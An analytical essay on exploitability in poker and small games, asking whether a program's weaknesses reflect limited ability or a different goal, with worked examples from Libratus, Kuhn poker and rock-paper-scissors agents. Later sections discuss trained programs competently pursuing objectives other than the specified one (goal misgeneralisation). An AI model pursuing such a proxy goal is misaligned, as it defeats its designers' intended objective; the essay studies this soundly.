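In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. The players shared $200,000 according to their results, so they had a reason to look hard for weaknesses. Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and beat each of the four individually. Brown and Sandholm put the statistical significance at 99.98 per cent. The professionals failed to find a winning counter-strategy during the match, but the margin does not measure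 how exploitable Libratus is.

### Almost nothing left to exploit

Two years earlier, Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta had reduced a poker program's exploitability almost to zero in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes and the number of raises. The game has about 1.4 × 10^13 decision points if equivalent situations, such as those that differ only by a swap of suits, are counted once. That is few enough to solve without grouping hands or rounding bets. The researchers ran a form of regret minimisation on 200 computers for 68.5 days, using 900 core-years. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand, compared with a previous best of about 37.

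They had set a target of 1 mbb/hand because they reasoned that nobody could notice a smaller weakness in a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over 61 million hands has a standard deviation of about 0.64 mbb. Multiplying that by 1.64, the usual factor for a one-sided test at 95 per cent confidence, gives a little over 1 mbb/hand. Even an opponent who exploited a weakness of that size perfectly would have about a one in twenty chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

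Cepheus's strategy was computed on the real game rather than a simplified version, so the main approximation left was that the calculation had stopped after 1,579 rounds of updates. Exploitability fell as the computation continued, as one would expect if the remaining weakness came from stopping early.

### Where the payoff is written down

Finding and fixing these weaknesses did not require asking what goal Libratus was optimizing for. Every simulated hand ends with a payoff in chips, regrets are sums of differences between these payoffs, and the subgame solver also compares strategies in chips. A reader can therefore check in the code whether the program optimizes the specified objective.

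Brown and Sandholm could have given the program the wrong objective, for example by scoring each hand as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the size of the pot. The solver would then have treated a pot of 20,000 chips like a pot of 200, and an opponent could have given up many small pots and won a few enormous ones. More computation would only have brought the program closer to the best strategy for the wrong score. But anyone checking the program could have seen the mistake in the lines that score a finished hand.

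A shortage of memory and computing time explains a blueprint's exploitability without a second goal. There is some support for the view that a blueprint pursues a different objective, winning the simplified game, and may do so very competently, since a perfect solution of that game can be badly exploitable in the real one. But both games score a finished hand in the same chips. The simplified game lacks distinctions between hands and between bets, and restoring them lowered exploitability in the small games. In limit hold'em, the Alberta researchers needed no such simplification and had almost no exploitability left.

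By contrast, training a neural network to play a game uses the payoff to adjust a large number of internal weights so that moves that led to wins become more likely. The finished network can then turn a position into move probabilities without using the payoff. The payoff has shaped the network's policy, but the network need not contain any representation of it, so a trained program may end up pursuing something that was merely correlated with winning during training.

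A finished blueprint is also only a table of probabilities, with no payoffs stored beside them. It is easier to diagnose than a large network because of how it was made. A known rule calculated each entry from payoffs in chips, and a proof establishes what the table approaches as the calculation continues. A researcher who finds a bad entry can check whether the cause was an overly coarse grouping of hands, a missing bet size or too few simulated hands. A large network's weights do not divide up in this way, so someone who finds a bad move has no such list of approximations to check.

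Some programs combine the two approaches. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a poker program that played 44,000 hands against professional players. The program solves part of the game again at each decision, much as Libratus does. On the first two betting rounds it looks only a limited distance ahead, and a trained network estimates what the hands are worth from there. It may be hard to say why the network gets a particular estimate wrong, but the estimate represents an amount of chips, so a researcher can measure the error by solving the position at greater length.

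## Whether a less exploitable player is a more able one

When Brown and Sandholm gave their programs finer distinctions between hands, or a sound way to recompute a strategy during play, exploitability usually fell, so it is natural to treat exploitability as a measure of how much ability a program lacks. The account that traces every weakness to a lack of ability depends on this link. If the link holds, the more exploitable of two programs should also be the weaker player. Checking this requires reliable exploitability figures, which are hard to get for large games.

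### Exact figures and lower bounds

To calculate exploitability exactly, a researcher fixes the program's strategy and works out a best response from the end of the game backwards. In poker the responder cannot see the program's cards, so at each decision point the calculation weights every hand the program might hold by how likely the program was to play as it did with that hand, then picks the action that earns the most on average. In Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with 936 decision points, this took Timbers and colleagues 30 millionths of a second. Approximating the answer by training an exploiter took them 150 seconds, so there is no reason to approximate exploitability when it can be calculated exactly.

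In no-limit hold'em the best response isn't available, so researchers have to settle for a good one. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised one called local best response that takes little computation. The method requires the probability that the program takes each action with each hand. It starts by treating all the two-card hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

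To choose its own action, local best response looks one step ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds P chips and there is no bet to call. If the program would fold to a bet of a chips with probability f, and local best response would win with probability w when the program calls, the bet is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a].

With 100 chips in the pot and a 40 per cent chance of winning, checking is worth 40 chips. If the program would fold to a bet of 100 chips 60 per cent of the time, and the bet would win 25 per cent of the time when called, betting is worth 60 + 0.4 × (50 − 75) = 50 chips. This is more than checking, so local best response bets.

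As with any exploiter, its winnings beyond the value of the game are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The value here is 0 because the players swap seats after every hand.

### What a failed exploiter leaves open

The lower bound that local best response gives on exploitability can be far too low. Lisý and Bowling tested their method on a player who always calls. With 200 big blinds at stake in each hand, a best response waits until all the cards are out, bets everything when it is ahead, and wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won nothing when they allowed it only to fold or call. Treating that result as a measurement of exploitability would imply that always calling, one of the worst strategies in poker, is unexploitable.

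The same thing happened with a more serious program, which distinguished every hand but considered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. Local best response lost 536 mbb/hand to it when limited to those two sizes, although a full best response with the same options wins 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, local best response won 2,403. A longer list of bets can also make local best response do worse. Against a 2013 program called Hyperborean, it won 619 mbb/hand when it could use all 56 sizes from the start. It won 5,062 when it had to check or call until the third round, which kept it from betting too much too early.

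A trained exploiter can fail for other reasons. Timbers and colleagues trained one against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of the program but not later ones. They think it never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from. The finished chess program still had flaws, since it could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5.

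*DeepStack* reports that local best response lost more than 350 mbb/hand to the program in every setting tested. The paper concludes that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses takes a deeper search. The result rules out the crude errors that local best response is good at finding, but it doesn't set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

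### Strong programs that would do better to fold

A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 per hand, and no opponent can win more than that from them. Lisý and Bowling compared this figure with the amounts that exploiters won from programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016.

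| Player | Most that local best response won (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean, 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot, 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1, 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Even allowing for sampling error, every program tested could lose more than 3,180 mbb/hand, over four times the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. Yet these were some of the best poker programs of their time, and the matches among the top three in 2016 were all decided by less than 24 mbb/hand. Slumbot also beat Act1, although Act1 had the lower measured exploitability. Both measurements are lower bounds, so this does not prove that the less exploitable program lost. The comparison with folding is safer, because the 750 is exact and the programs' true exploitability can only be higher than the table shows.

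*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes these losses to the rounding of unfamiliar bets. Lisý and Bowling's results point more to the grouping of hands. They won the 4,789 mbb/hand from the 2014 Hyperborean using only bet sizes already in its simplified game, so it had no bets to round. Rounding and grouping are both known simplifications, and it is fair to call a weakness that comes from either one a lack of ability. But a player who folds every hand needs no skill at poker, not even the ability to tell a pair of aces from a seven and a two, and is still less exploitable than Slumbot because folding limits its losses.

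### Winning more while risking more

A change to a single program can also raise both its winnings and its exploitability. Before Libratus played the professionals, Brown and Sandholm tested it against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the winner of the 2016 competition. Playing only its precomputed blueprint, Libratus lost by 8 mbb/hand, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 15. They then adjusted its strategy for the last two betting rounds with standard methods, such as removing low-probability actions, and Libratus won by 18 mbb/hand, with a margin of 21.

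Both results are consistent with no true difference between the programs. If the two tests were independent, the improvement of 26 has a margin of error of about 26, so it is weak evidence on its own. Brown and Sandholm say that removing rare actions generally helps against programs that do not adjust, but also makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They could not measure the increase in exploitability in the full game.

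The number-picking game described earlier shows how this can happen. With γ = 0.001, the first player picks 3 about once in 1,500 rounds at equilibrium. Suppose the player drops the 3 and picks 1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. Against an opponent who never picks 3, the player earns slightly more than before, because no rounds are wasted on a number that cannot match. But the player earns nothing against an opponent who always picks 3, so the player's exploitability has risen from 0 to the full value of the game.

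For the match against the professionals, Brown and Sandholm did not remove rare actions in the last two rounds. They relied on subgame solving there, and with it Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand. Safe subgame solving had also reduced exploitability in the small games. So subgame solving made the program stronger and less exploitable, while removing rare actions apparently made it stronger but more exploitable.

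### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues provide a broader comparison, with exact exploitability for five games much larger than Leduc hold'em. One is a version of Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. The other four are board games in which neither player sees the other's moves. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and in phantom tic-tac-toe, they try to get three in a row. Each also has an "abrupt" version, in which a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

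| Game | Situations a player can tell apart | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Their software avoids storing the whole game tree and calculates exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. They used it to compare seven learning algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods, which train by self-play and gradually make moves more likely if they did better than expected. Many researchers had thought such methods unsuitable for games with hidden information, and had designed more complicated algorithms that borrow from methods proven to converge to equilibrium. The other four came from this work.

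For each pairing of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran each pairing's five best combinations ten more times, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the experiment took over 345,000 hours of processor time. None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic ones, and most did much worse.

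Policy-gradient methods often include a bonus for keeping the choice of moves random, and the size of this bonus had a particularly large effect. Bonuses between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best results on average, while popular software libraries use 0.01 or less by default. A larger bonus than usual made the program harder to exploit, even though the bonus rewards it for something other than winning.

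Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled which type of algorithm is better. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, and longer training or different settings might have changed the ranking.

When the researchers played the trained programs against each other, the algorithms ranked in much the same order as they had by exploitability. This is the best evidence here for treating exploitability as a measure of strength, and it is compatible with the poker results. A program with very low exploitability cannot lose much to any opponent, but one with high exploitability loses heavily only to an opponent that finds its weakness, and the programs in the poker competition did not search for one another's weaknesses. Low exploitability is therefore good evidence that a program is strong, but high exploitability is much weaker evidence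 that it plays badly.

### When one losing line costs everything

In games like chess and Go, high exploitability may reveal almost nothing about strength. Consider a game that always ends in a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth −1, with no chance and no hidden information. A program that never randomises starts from a position that perfect play would win, so the value is 1. If any sequence of moves beats the program, an opponent can repeat that sequence, and the program will repeat its replies and lose every time. Its exploitability is then

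1 − (−1) = 2,

which is the whole difference between winning and losing. The only other possible figure is 0, for a program that nobody can beat from that position.

A champion who loses only to one obscure sequence of forty moves and a novice who loses to everyone therefore both have an exploitability of 2. Timbers and colleagues make the same comparison between a strong chess program with a single flaw and a program that always resigns. If the starting position is theoretically lost, the value is −1 and no player can do worse, so the champion and the novice both have an exploitability of 0. Averaging over the two seats gives each an exploitability of 1.

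A measure saturates when it reaches its maximum in this way. Chance and randomised play can prevent saturation. If the champion goes wrong only one time in ten against the obscure sequence, and no other attack works better, the champion's exploitability is 0.2. Exploitability rarely saturates in poker because the cards vary and the amounts won and lost range from a few chips to a whole stack.

Hidden information alone does not prevent saturation. Rudolph and colleagues found that the first player in 3 × 3 Dark Hex can win every time without randomising. For one of the specialised algorithms, at least half of the combinations of settings they sampled produced programs with the maximum exploitability of 1 in this game, averaged over the two seats. Some of those programs may have been much better than others, but exploitability does not distinguish them.

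### How hard a weakness is to find

Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an exploiter needs. An exploiter can beat the resigning program at once, but it may need a long time to find the strong program's flaw. In Go, their exploiter won through a quirk in how computer Go scores finished games, and it eventually beat AlphaZero however long AlphaZero searched. But it needed more training when AlphaZero searched more, which matches the ordinary idea that more search makes a program stronger.

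However, the difficulty of finding a weakness is separate from its size. In a simplified form of hold'em, local best response needs to look only one step ahead to win nearly all the possible winnings from a player who always folds. It finds only 65 per cent of the possible winnings against a player who acts at random, although that player can lose almost six times as much. Ranking the two players by how easily an exploiter beats them would therefore wrongly place the folding player as the more exploitable.

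The measured loss also depends on the exploiter. The trained exploiter found 99 per cent of what the random player could lose. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69 per cent, while local best response found 99 per cent. So a program may look strong because the exploiter is bad at finding its particular weaknesses.

Another option is to limit the exploiter's computation and report how much it wins. If B is the set of opponents that fit within the limit, the quantity is

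v − min over y in B of u(x, y).

This measure can separate the champion from the novice, because a small budget may be enough to beat the novice but not the champion. It is still an amount of payoff, and it can never exceed exploitability. But it can be 0 or negative for a strategy far from equilibrium, and it depends on the researcher's choice of budget and method.

Neither substitute measures distance from equilibrium. When an exploiter succeeds, its winnings set a minimum for that distance, because a program that plays almost like an equilibrium can lose only a little. A failed exploiter does not show that the program is close to equilibrium. The distance is at most the constant K discussed earlier times the true exploitability, and the exploiter's result is only a lower bound on that exploitability.

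### The worst case as one kind of ability

A defender of the account can reply that exploitability is meant to measure the ability to secure the value of the game against any opponent, not strength against ordinary ones. That ability is the one that matters when an opponent has time to study a program. Slumbot lacked it, although it did well in competition. A champion with one losing line also lacks it, and opponents can beat the champion once that line is published.

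This reply is right about what exploitability measures, and it explains why Brown and Sandholm cared about exploitability when preparing to face the professionals. But it again makes the account true by definition, unless someone can point to what the player is missing. Brown and Sandholm could name the bet sizes Libratus left out and the hands it grouped together. The champion and the novice are missing very different things, and a figure of 2 for each does not identify them.

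The reply also does not easily account for a player who is exploitable on purpose. Li and Huang built a program that starts with a near-equilibrium strategy for small games such as Leduc hold'em. When it has enough evidence that an opponent is making mistakes, it switches to a strategy that wins more from them. Before each switch, it calculates the new strategy's exploitability exactly and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a fixed limit. Against one flawed opponent, a halfway strategy of this kind captured 46 per cent of the extra winnings available, with only 6 per cent of the exploitability of a full best response. The program could have kept to its safer strategy, so it is exploitable because it takes a limited risk for a higher payoff, not because it is unable to play safely.

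The defender can still blame a loss by such a program on its lack of knowledge about the opponent, as with the player who always chose paper. But explaining a loss also requires showing that the winner used the weakness. Slumbot lost to Baby Tartanian8 by about 12 mbb/hand, although local best response could win 4,020 mbb/hand from it. A weakness of that size makes a small loss possible, but it hardly explains why Slumbot lost to that opponent and beat Act1.

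## How different goals can produce the same exploitability

A player's exploitability does not show whether the player lacks any ability. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent with an extra goal can play exactly the same strategy as an agent that wants only to win but cannot play freely. The constructed example below shows this using only the usual payoffs of 1, 0 and −1.

### Two agents, one strategy

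Agent A scores each round as the rules do but also collects a private bonus of 0.6 whenever it plays rock. It trains by self-play against a copy that has the same bonus, and training stops at the symmetric equilibrium, where both copies use the same mix and neither gains by changing it. If the mix gives rock, paper and scissors the probabilities r, p and s, then against the copy

- rock earns s − p + 0.6,
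- paper earns r − s,
- scissors earns p − r.

All three gestures must earn the same amount, or A would switch to the best of them. A mix that left out a gesture could not be an equilibrium here, because one of the copies could then gain by switching. The three amounts add up to 0.6, so each is 0.2. This gives r = s + 0.2 and p = r + 0.2. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A plays rock (r) 5/15 of the time, paper (p) 8/15 and scissors (s) 2/15.

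Agent B has no bonus and wants only to win, but it can play scissors at most 2/15 of the time. It looks for the strategy with the best worst case against opponents who have no such limit. Consider an opponent who plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. That opponent's average score against B is

2/3 × (r − s) + 1/3 × (p − r) = (r + p − 2s)/3 = 1/3 − s.

B therefore loses at least 1/3 − 2/15 = 0.2 a round to this opponent, however it divides its play between rock and paper. To lose no more than 0.2 to any opponent, B must play scissors as often as it can and make both r − s and p − r equal to 0.2. So B also plays rock 5/15, paper 8/15 and scissors 2/15.

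Against this shared strategy, always playing rock loses an average of 6/15 a round, while always playing paper or always playing scissors wins 3/15, so both agents have an exploitability of 0.2. Observing more rounds would not tell the agents apart, but experiments that change the bonus or lift the limit can.

Anyone who tried to infer A's preference from its play would probably get it wrong. A prefers rock, but it plays rock exactly as often as an agent with no bonus does, and it overplays paper. The bonus also makes rock more attractive to the copy, so A has to play more paper to keep the copy from choosing rock every time.

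B's strategy depends on preparing for opponents that don't share its limit on scissors. Had B trained against a copy with the same limit, it would have played paper 13 times in 15 and never rock, because the copy couldn't play scissors often enough to exploit this. An unrestricted opponent could then win an average of 13/15 per round by always playing scissors.

### When a bonus costs nothing

Agent A's weakness depends on both its goal and how it pursues it. Suppose A stops training against a copy of itself and instead maximises the total payoff, including the bonus, that it can guarantee against any opponent. If it receives a bonus of b each time it plays rock, it compares the extra bonus from playing more rock with the extra amount it could lose.

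Starting from the even mix, A can play more rock with the smallest loss by playing less paper. If A moves a probability of t from paper to rock, an opponent who always plays paper wins t a round, and A collects an extra bt. A therefore gains overall only if b is greater than 1. Once A has no paper left, any further rock must replace scissors, which beats paper. Moving a further t from scissors to rock adds 2t to A's loss per round, so A gains from it only if b is greater than 2.

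| Bonus for each rock | Rock, paper, scissors | Guaranteed total | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | b/3 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | (2b − 1)/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2 | 1, 0, 0 | b − 1 | 1 |

With a bonus of 0.6, this version of A plays the even mix and nobody can exploit it. The version trained by self-play has the same goal but an exploitability of 0.2. They differ because, with the bonus, the game between A and its copy is no longer zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy does not necessarily guarantee A the highest possible total. The self-play mix guarantees A a total of 0, while the even mix would have guaranteed 0.2.

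The bonus is still part of why A can lose, because without it the same training would have led to the even mix. A defender of the ability account could say that the self-play version is bad at its own goal, and its guarantee is indeed worse than it could have been. But it is also playing as well as possible against the opponent it trained with.

In every finite zero-sum game, as in rock-paper-scissors, a player can have a small extra goal without becoming exploitable. Each such game has the constant K discussed earlier. If a bonus for the player's own moves grows by less than 1/K per unit of distance from equilibrium, a player who maximises its guaranteed total always plays an equilibrium strategy. When K is very large, only a tiny bonus is sure to be harmless.

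### How much damage a wrong goal can do

The same kind of reasoning limits the harm from a goal that is nearly right. Let u be the true payoff and let w be the payoff the agent actually maximises. Suppose the two never differ by more than d, whatever strategies the players use. Let x̂ be a maximin strategy for w, and let x* be one for u, so that x* guarantees the value v. Then

min_y u(x̂, y) ≥ min_y w(x̂, y) − d
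≥ min_y w(x*, y) − d
≥ min_y u(x*, y) − 2d = v − 2d.

The first and third steps each replace one payoff with the other, which changes the value by at most d. The second step holds because x̂ has the highest worst-case payoff under w. The exploitability of x̂ is therefore at most 2d.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a player has two moves, worth 0 and −2d whatever the opponent does. If the agent values both at −d, each value is off by d, the moves tie, and the agent may choose the worse one, losing 2d. Similar results hold for equilibria in games that need not be zero-sum. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (2024) proves that if players follow an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are within δ of the true ones, no player can gain more than 2δ by switching strategies. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves a version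 for games whose payoffs researchers can only estimate.

When A maximises its guarantee, the bonus adds between 0 and b to the true payoff. Subtracting b/2 from every outcome doesn't change A's choices and leaves an error of at most b/2, so A's exploitability is at most b. The values in the table are well below that limit. When A is trained by self-play, the bound applies to a payoff that also counts the copy's bonus as A's loss. The error can then be as large as 0.6, which gives a bound of 1.2. This bound is uninformative because no strategy in this game has an exploitability above 1.

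The bound also gives the smallest error in a goal that could explain a given weakness by itself. Local best response won 4,020 mbb/hand from the poker program Slumbot. If Slumbot had played a maximin strategy for some mistaken payoff, that payoff would have had to differ from the true one by at least 2,010 mbb/hand for some pair of strategies, even after adding the constant that brought the two payoffs closest. That is a large error, about two big blinds per hand.

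### A very wrong goal with no exploitability

The converse of the bound fails, because an agent with low exploitability may have a goal nothing like the specified one. For example, an agent that wants to lose at rock-paper-scissors has payoff −u. If it maximises the payoff it can guarantee, it has to prepare for an opponent who is also trying to lose, and who would play scissors if the agent favoured rock. It therefore plays the three moves with equal probability, and its exploitability is 0.

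An observer therefore can't tell whether a player who uses the even mix wants to win, wants to lose or doesn't care. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not help. For example, an agent that maximises a reward behaves identically to one that minimises the negative of that reward, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

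Agents A and B are harder to dismiss than the theorem because each has an understandable goal and chooses sensibly, given what it can do and which opponents it prepares for. The theorem's proof uses a planner that ignores the reward, and few people would explain a chess game with such a planner.

Researchers inferring goals from play in games run into the same difficulty. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. An observer sees both choose stag. If this is an equilibrium, each hunter must do at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. The observer learns nothing about the payoffs when the other hunts hare, which could be very high or very low.

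More observations of the same kind may not help identify an agent's goal. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, construct a game in which a learner watches a player respond to one fixed strategy. Whatever that strategy is, and however long the learner watches, it may be unable to distinguish reward functions that would make the player respond differently to other strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when the fixed opponent plays each gesture with equal probability. Every gesture then breaks even on average, so an agent that wants to lose has no reason to choose differently from one that wants to win.

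### Many equilibria in three-card poker

Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium strategy, but in games with several, a player can choose whichever it prefers without becoming exploitable. The standard small example is Kuhn poker, a form of poker that the mathematician Harold Kuhn made simple enough to solve by hand.

Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a three-card deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player may check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet may call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already in. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

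Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, found that the value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand and that the first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. They form a family with one free choice, the probability α of bluffing by betting with the jack, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The rest follows from it. The first player

- bets the king with probability 3α,
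- always checks the queen, and then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3,
- folds the jack to a bet and calls any bet with the king.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to bluff with the jack a third of the time after a check and to call a bet with the queen a third of the time.

Betting the king three times as often as the jack leaves the second player nothing to exploit. When the second player has the queen and faces a bet, the first player has the king three times out of four. Calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips three quarters of the time, for an average of −1, the same as folding. Betting the king more often also weakens the first player's checks. The second player could then profit by bluffing with the jack, so the first player has to call more often with the queen.

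Every strategy in the family has an exploitability of 0, even though the first player would seem timid to an observer at one end of the family and bold at the other. The timid strategy never opens with a bet, even with the king. The bold one always bets the king, bluffs with a third of jacks and calls with two thirds of queens.

A bonus can lead an agent to choose one end of the range of equilibrium strategies. Suppose an agent playing first collects a bonus each time it bets the jack, and maximises its guaranteed total. With any bonus below one chip, it bluffs with the jack a third of the time, the most it can bluff without reducing its guaranteed winnings from the game itself. If it bluffs more often, the second player can gain by always calling with the queen. Each extra bluff then loses two chips where checking would have lost one, so it raises the agent's total only if the bonus is above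 one chip. With such a bonus, the agent always bluffs, and its exploitability is 2/9.

If the agent instead pays a fine for bluffing with the jack, it never bluffs, and its exploitability stays at 0. This holds however large the fine is, even though a fine of a million chips makes the agent's payoff very different from the true one.

This freedom depends on the exact stakes. Kuhn noted that an arbitrarily small change to any game's payoffs can produce a game with unique optimal strategies. In his game, if the bet is slightly smaller than the opening chip, the first player has one optimal strategy, which always bets the king and still bluffs. If the bet is slightly larger, the first player never bluffs and never opens by betting the king. So two agents that misjudge the bet by a tiny amount in opposite directions could play strategies from opposite ends of the family, and by the 2d bound neither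 would be appreciably exploitable in the real game.

### Choosing an equilibrium in training

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026), a preprint from September, tests whether a researcher can pick the equilibrium in advance. It uses a form of self-play that penalises the learner for straying from a reference strategy. Training periodically replaces the reference with the learner's current strategy, which lets the learner reach an equilibrium instead of a compromise between winning and staying near the reference. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level, learned by a method of this kind.

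Leal set the initial reference to the desired equilibrium in Kuhn poker and four small games that each fit in a single payoff table. Each game had nine targets and 20 independent runs. The final strategies missed the requested probability, such as the rate of bluffing with the jack, by 0.007 on average. Their median exploitability, the sum of both players' possible gains, was a negligible 0.00005 according to the main results or 0.00009 according to the preprint's list of contributions.

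A control experiment tested whether the final strategy depended on the reference or on the strategy at the start of training. Learners that started by bluffing 5 per cent of the time, with a reference that bluffed 30 per cent, ended at 30 per cent. When the two figures were swapped, they ended at 5 per cent. Steering sometimes failed in one of the table games, where training aimed for a probability of 0.32 but reached about 0.186. The resulting strategy was also an equilibrium, so its exploitability did not show that training had missed its target.

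The penalty is literally a second objective, because training rewards something besides winning. When Leal kept the reference fixed at a strategy that was not an equilibrium, this objective conflicted with winning, and exploitability settled between 0.08 and 0.25. When the reference was at an equilibrium, the two objectives did not conflict, and the penalty had almost no effect on exploitability.

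A stable habit, though, is not always evidence of a goal. *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, an earlier preprint (Leal, 2026), compared standard methods on the same games with no attempt at steering. In Kuhn poker, a self-play method with a moving reference that began as the even mix learned to bluff with the jack 18 per cent of the time, while CFR+, a form of regret minimisation, learned to do so 6.8 per cent of the time. Both optimised the same payoff in chips, so the higher bluffing rate came from the learning method.

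According to both preprints, the choice of equilibrium matters only against fixed opponents who do not play an equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, all nine steered strategies earned within about 0.0001 of −1/18 against a best response, but those that bluffed more earned more against opponents who folded too often. The effect was small in the earlier preprint's tests, where the earnings of the two methods' strategies differed by at most 0.0181 chips a hand in Kuhn poker and by less than half that in the table games.

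In Kuhn poker, every strategy in the family earns the first player exactly −1/18, however often the second player bluffs with the jack or calls with the queen. The strategies earn different amounts only when the second player makes a clear blunder, and which one earns more depends on the blunder. The table compares the two ends of the family against opponents who make one particular mistake whenever they can and otherwise play their equilibrium strategy.

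| Second player's mistake | First player never bluffs | First player bluffs a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the jack | −1/18 | 1/9 |
| Bets the queen after a check | 1/9 | −1/18 |

A player profits from the first mistake only by betting the king, and from the second only by checking it and waiting. The difference of 1/6 of a chip is much larger than the one in the preprint because these mistakes are extreme and the strategies are as far apart as the family allows.

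All this evidence comes from games with at most twelve decision points, where a computer can calculate payoffs and best responses exactly. It is unknown whether steering works as cleanly in a game as large as hold'em.

### Whether a costless goal is a failure

A defender of the ability account can accept these examples and reply that an agent has not failed if its goal loses it nothing in the game. The player who is fined for bluffing still guarantees itself as much as any player could. Its distaste for bluffing is real, but there is no loss for it to explain. This is a good answer for someone who needs a program that strangers cannot beat at Kuhn poker.

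An unexploitable strategy can still respond badly to an opponent's mistake. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a full deck, and the first player may either end the game with no payment or offer the second player $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. A standard algorithm found an equilibrium in which the second player, if asked, always guesses that it is. This guess is wrong 51 times in 52, but it costs nothing against a sensible opponent, who never makes the offer. If a careless opponent does make it, the second player loses out on about $962 on average compared with guessing that the card is not the ace of spades.

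As Miltersen and Sørensen put it, a player with such a strategy "will gladly give back any 'gift'". The second player's exploitability is 0 because even the absurd guess cannot lose money. Most people would say that something has gone wrong, even though nothing has failed in the account's narrow sense, and exploitability doesn't show what the problem is. The player might like guessing the ace of spades or be bad at probability. In the actual case, the algorithm had no basis for preferring one guess to the other, because its calculation assumed that the player would never be asked to guess.

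The reply also doesn't cover the version of agent A that trained by self-play. Its preference for rock makes it lose 0.2 a round against the right opponent, the same amount that B loses by playing too few scissors. A's goal helps to explain its loss. That loss counts as a shortfall of ability only under the account's unstated assumption that the agent aims at the specified objective, which A does not.

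Whether a goal makes an agent exploitable also depends on the stakes. The version of A that maximises its guarantee is unexploitable with a bonus of 0.6 when each round is worth 1. If each round is worth only 0.5, the bonus is 1.2 times the stake, and the agent stops playing paper and can lose a third of the stake per round. At 0.25 a round, the bonus is 2.4 times the stake, and the agent always plays rock and can lose every round, although its goal and skill are the same.

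## How to tell a wrong goal from a limited ability

Agent A collects a private bonus for playing rock, and agent B can play scissors at most 2/15 of the time. Both use the same strategy and lose 0.2 a round to the best opponent, so we need another kind of evidence to tell which has the wrong goal and which has the limited ability. Researchers face a similar problem when a trained program fails in a situation unlike those it trained on.

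### Two kinds of robustness

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, described two ways such a program can fail. It may break down and achieve nothing in particular, or it may stay competent and achieve something other than what its designers trained it for. A single score for how well a program copes outside training doesn't distinguish between these failures, so Mikulik proposed one score for capability and another for alignment, meaning how well the program's objective matches the one used in training. On this view, greater robustness is not always an improvement, because designers may prefer a program with the wrong objective to become thoroughly confused in new situations.

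Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either score. A commenter, William_S, suggested a way to measure capability by itself. Researchers would infer from the program's behaviour which reward it seems to pursue, train a new program until it does equally well by that reward, and count the training steps. They would therefore have to infer the reward before they could measure capability. Since A and B behave identically, researchers would have to infer the same reward for both.

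### The coin at the end of the level

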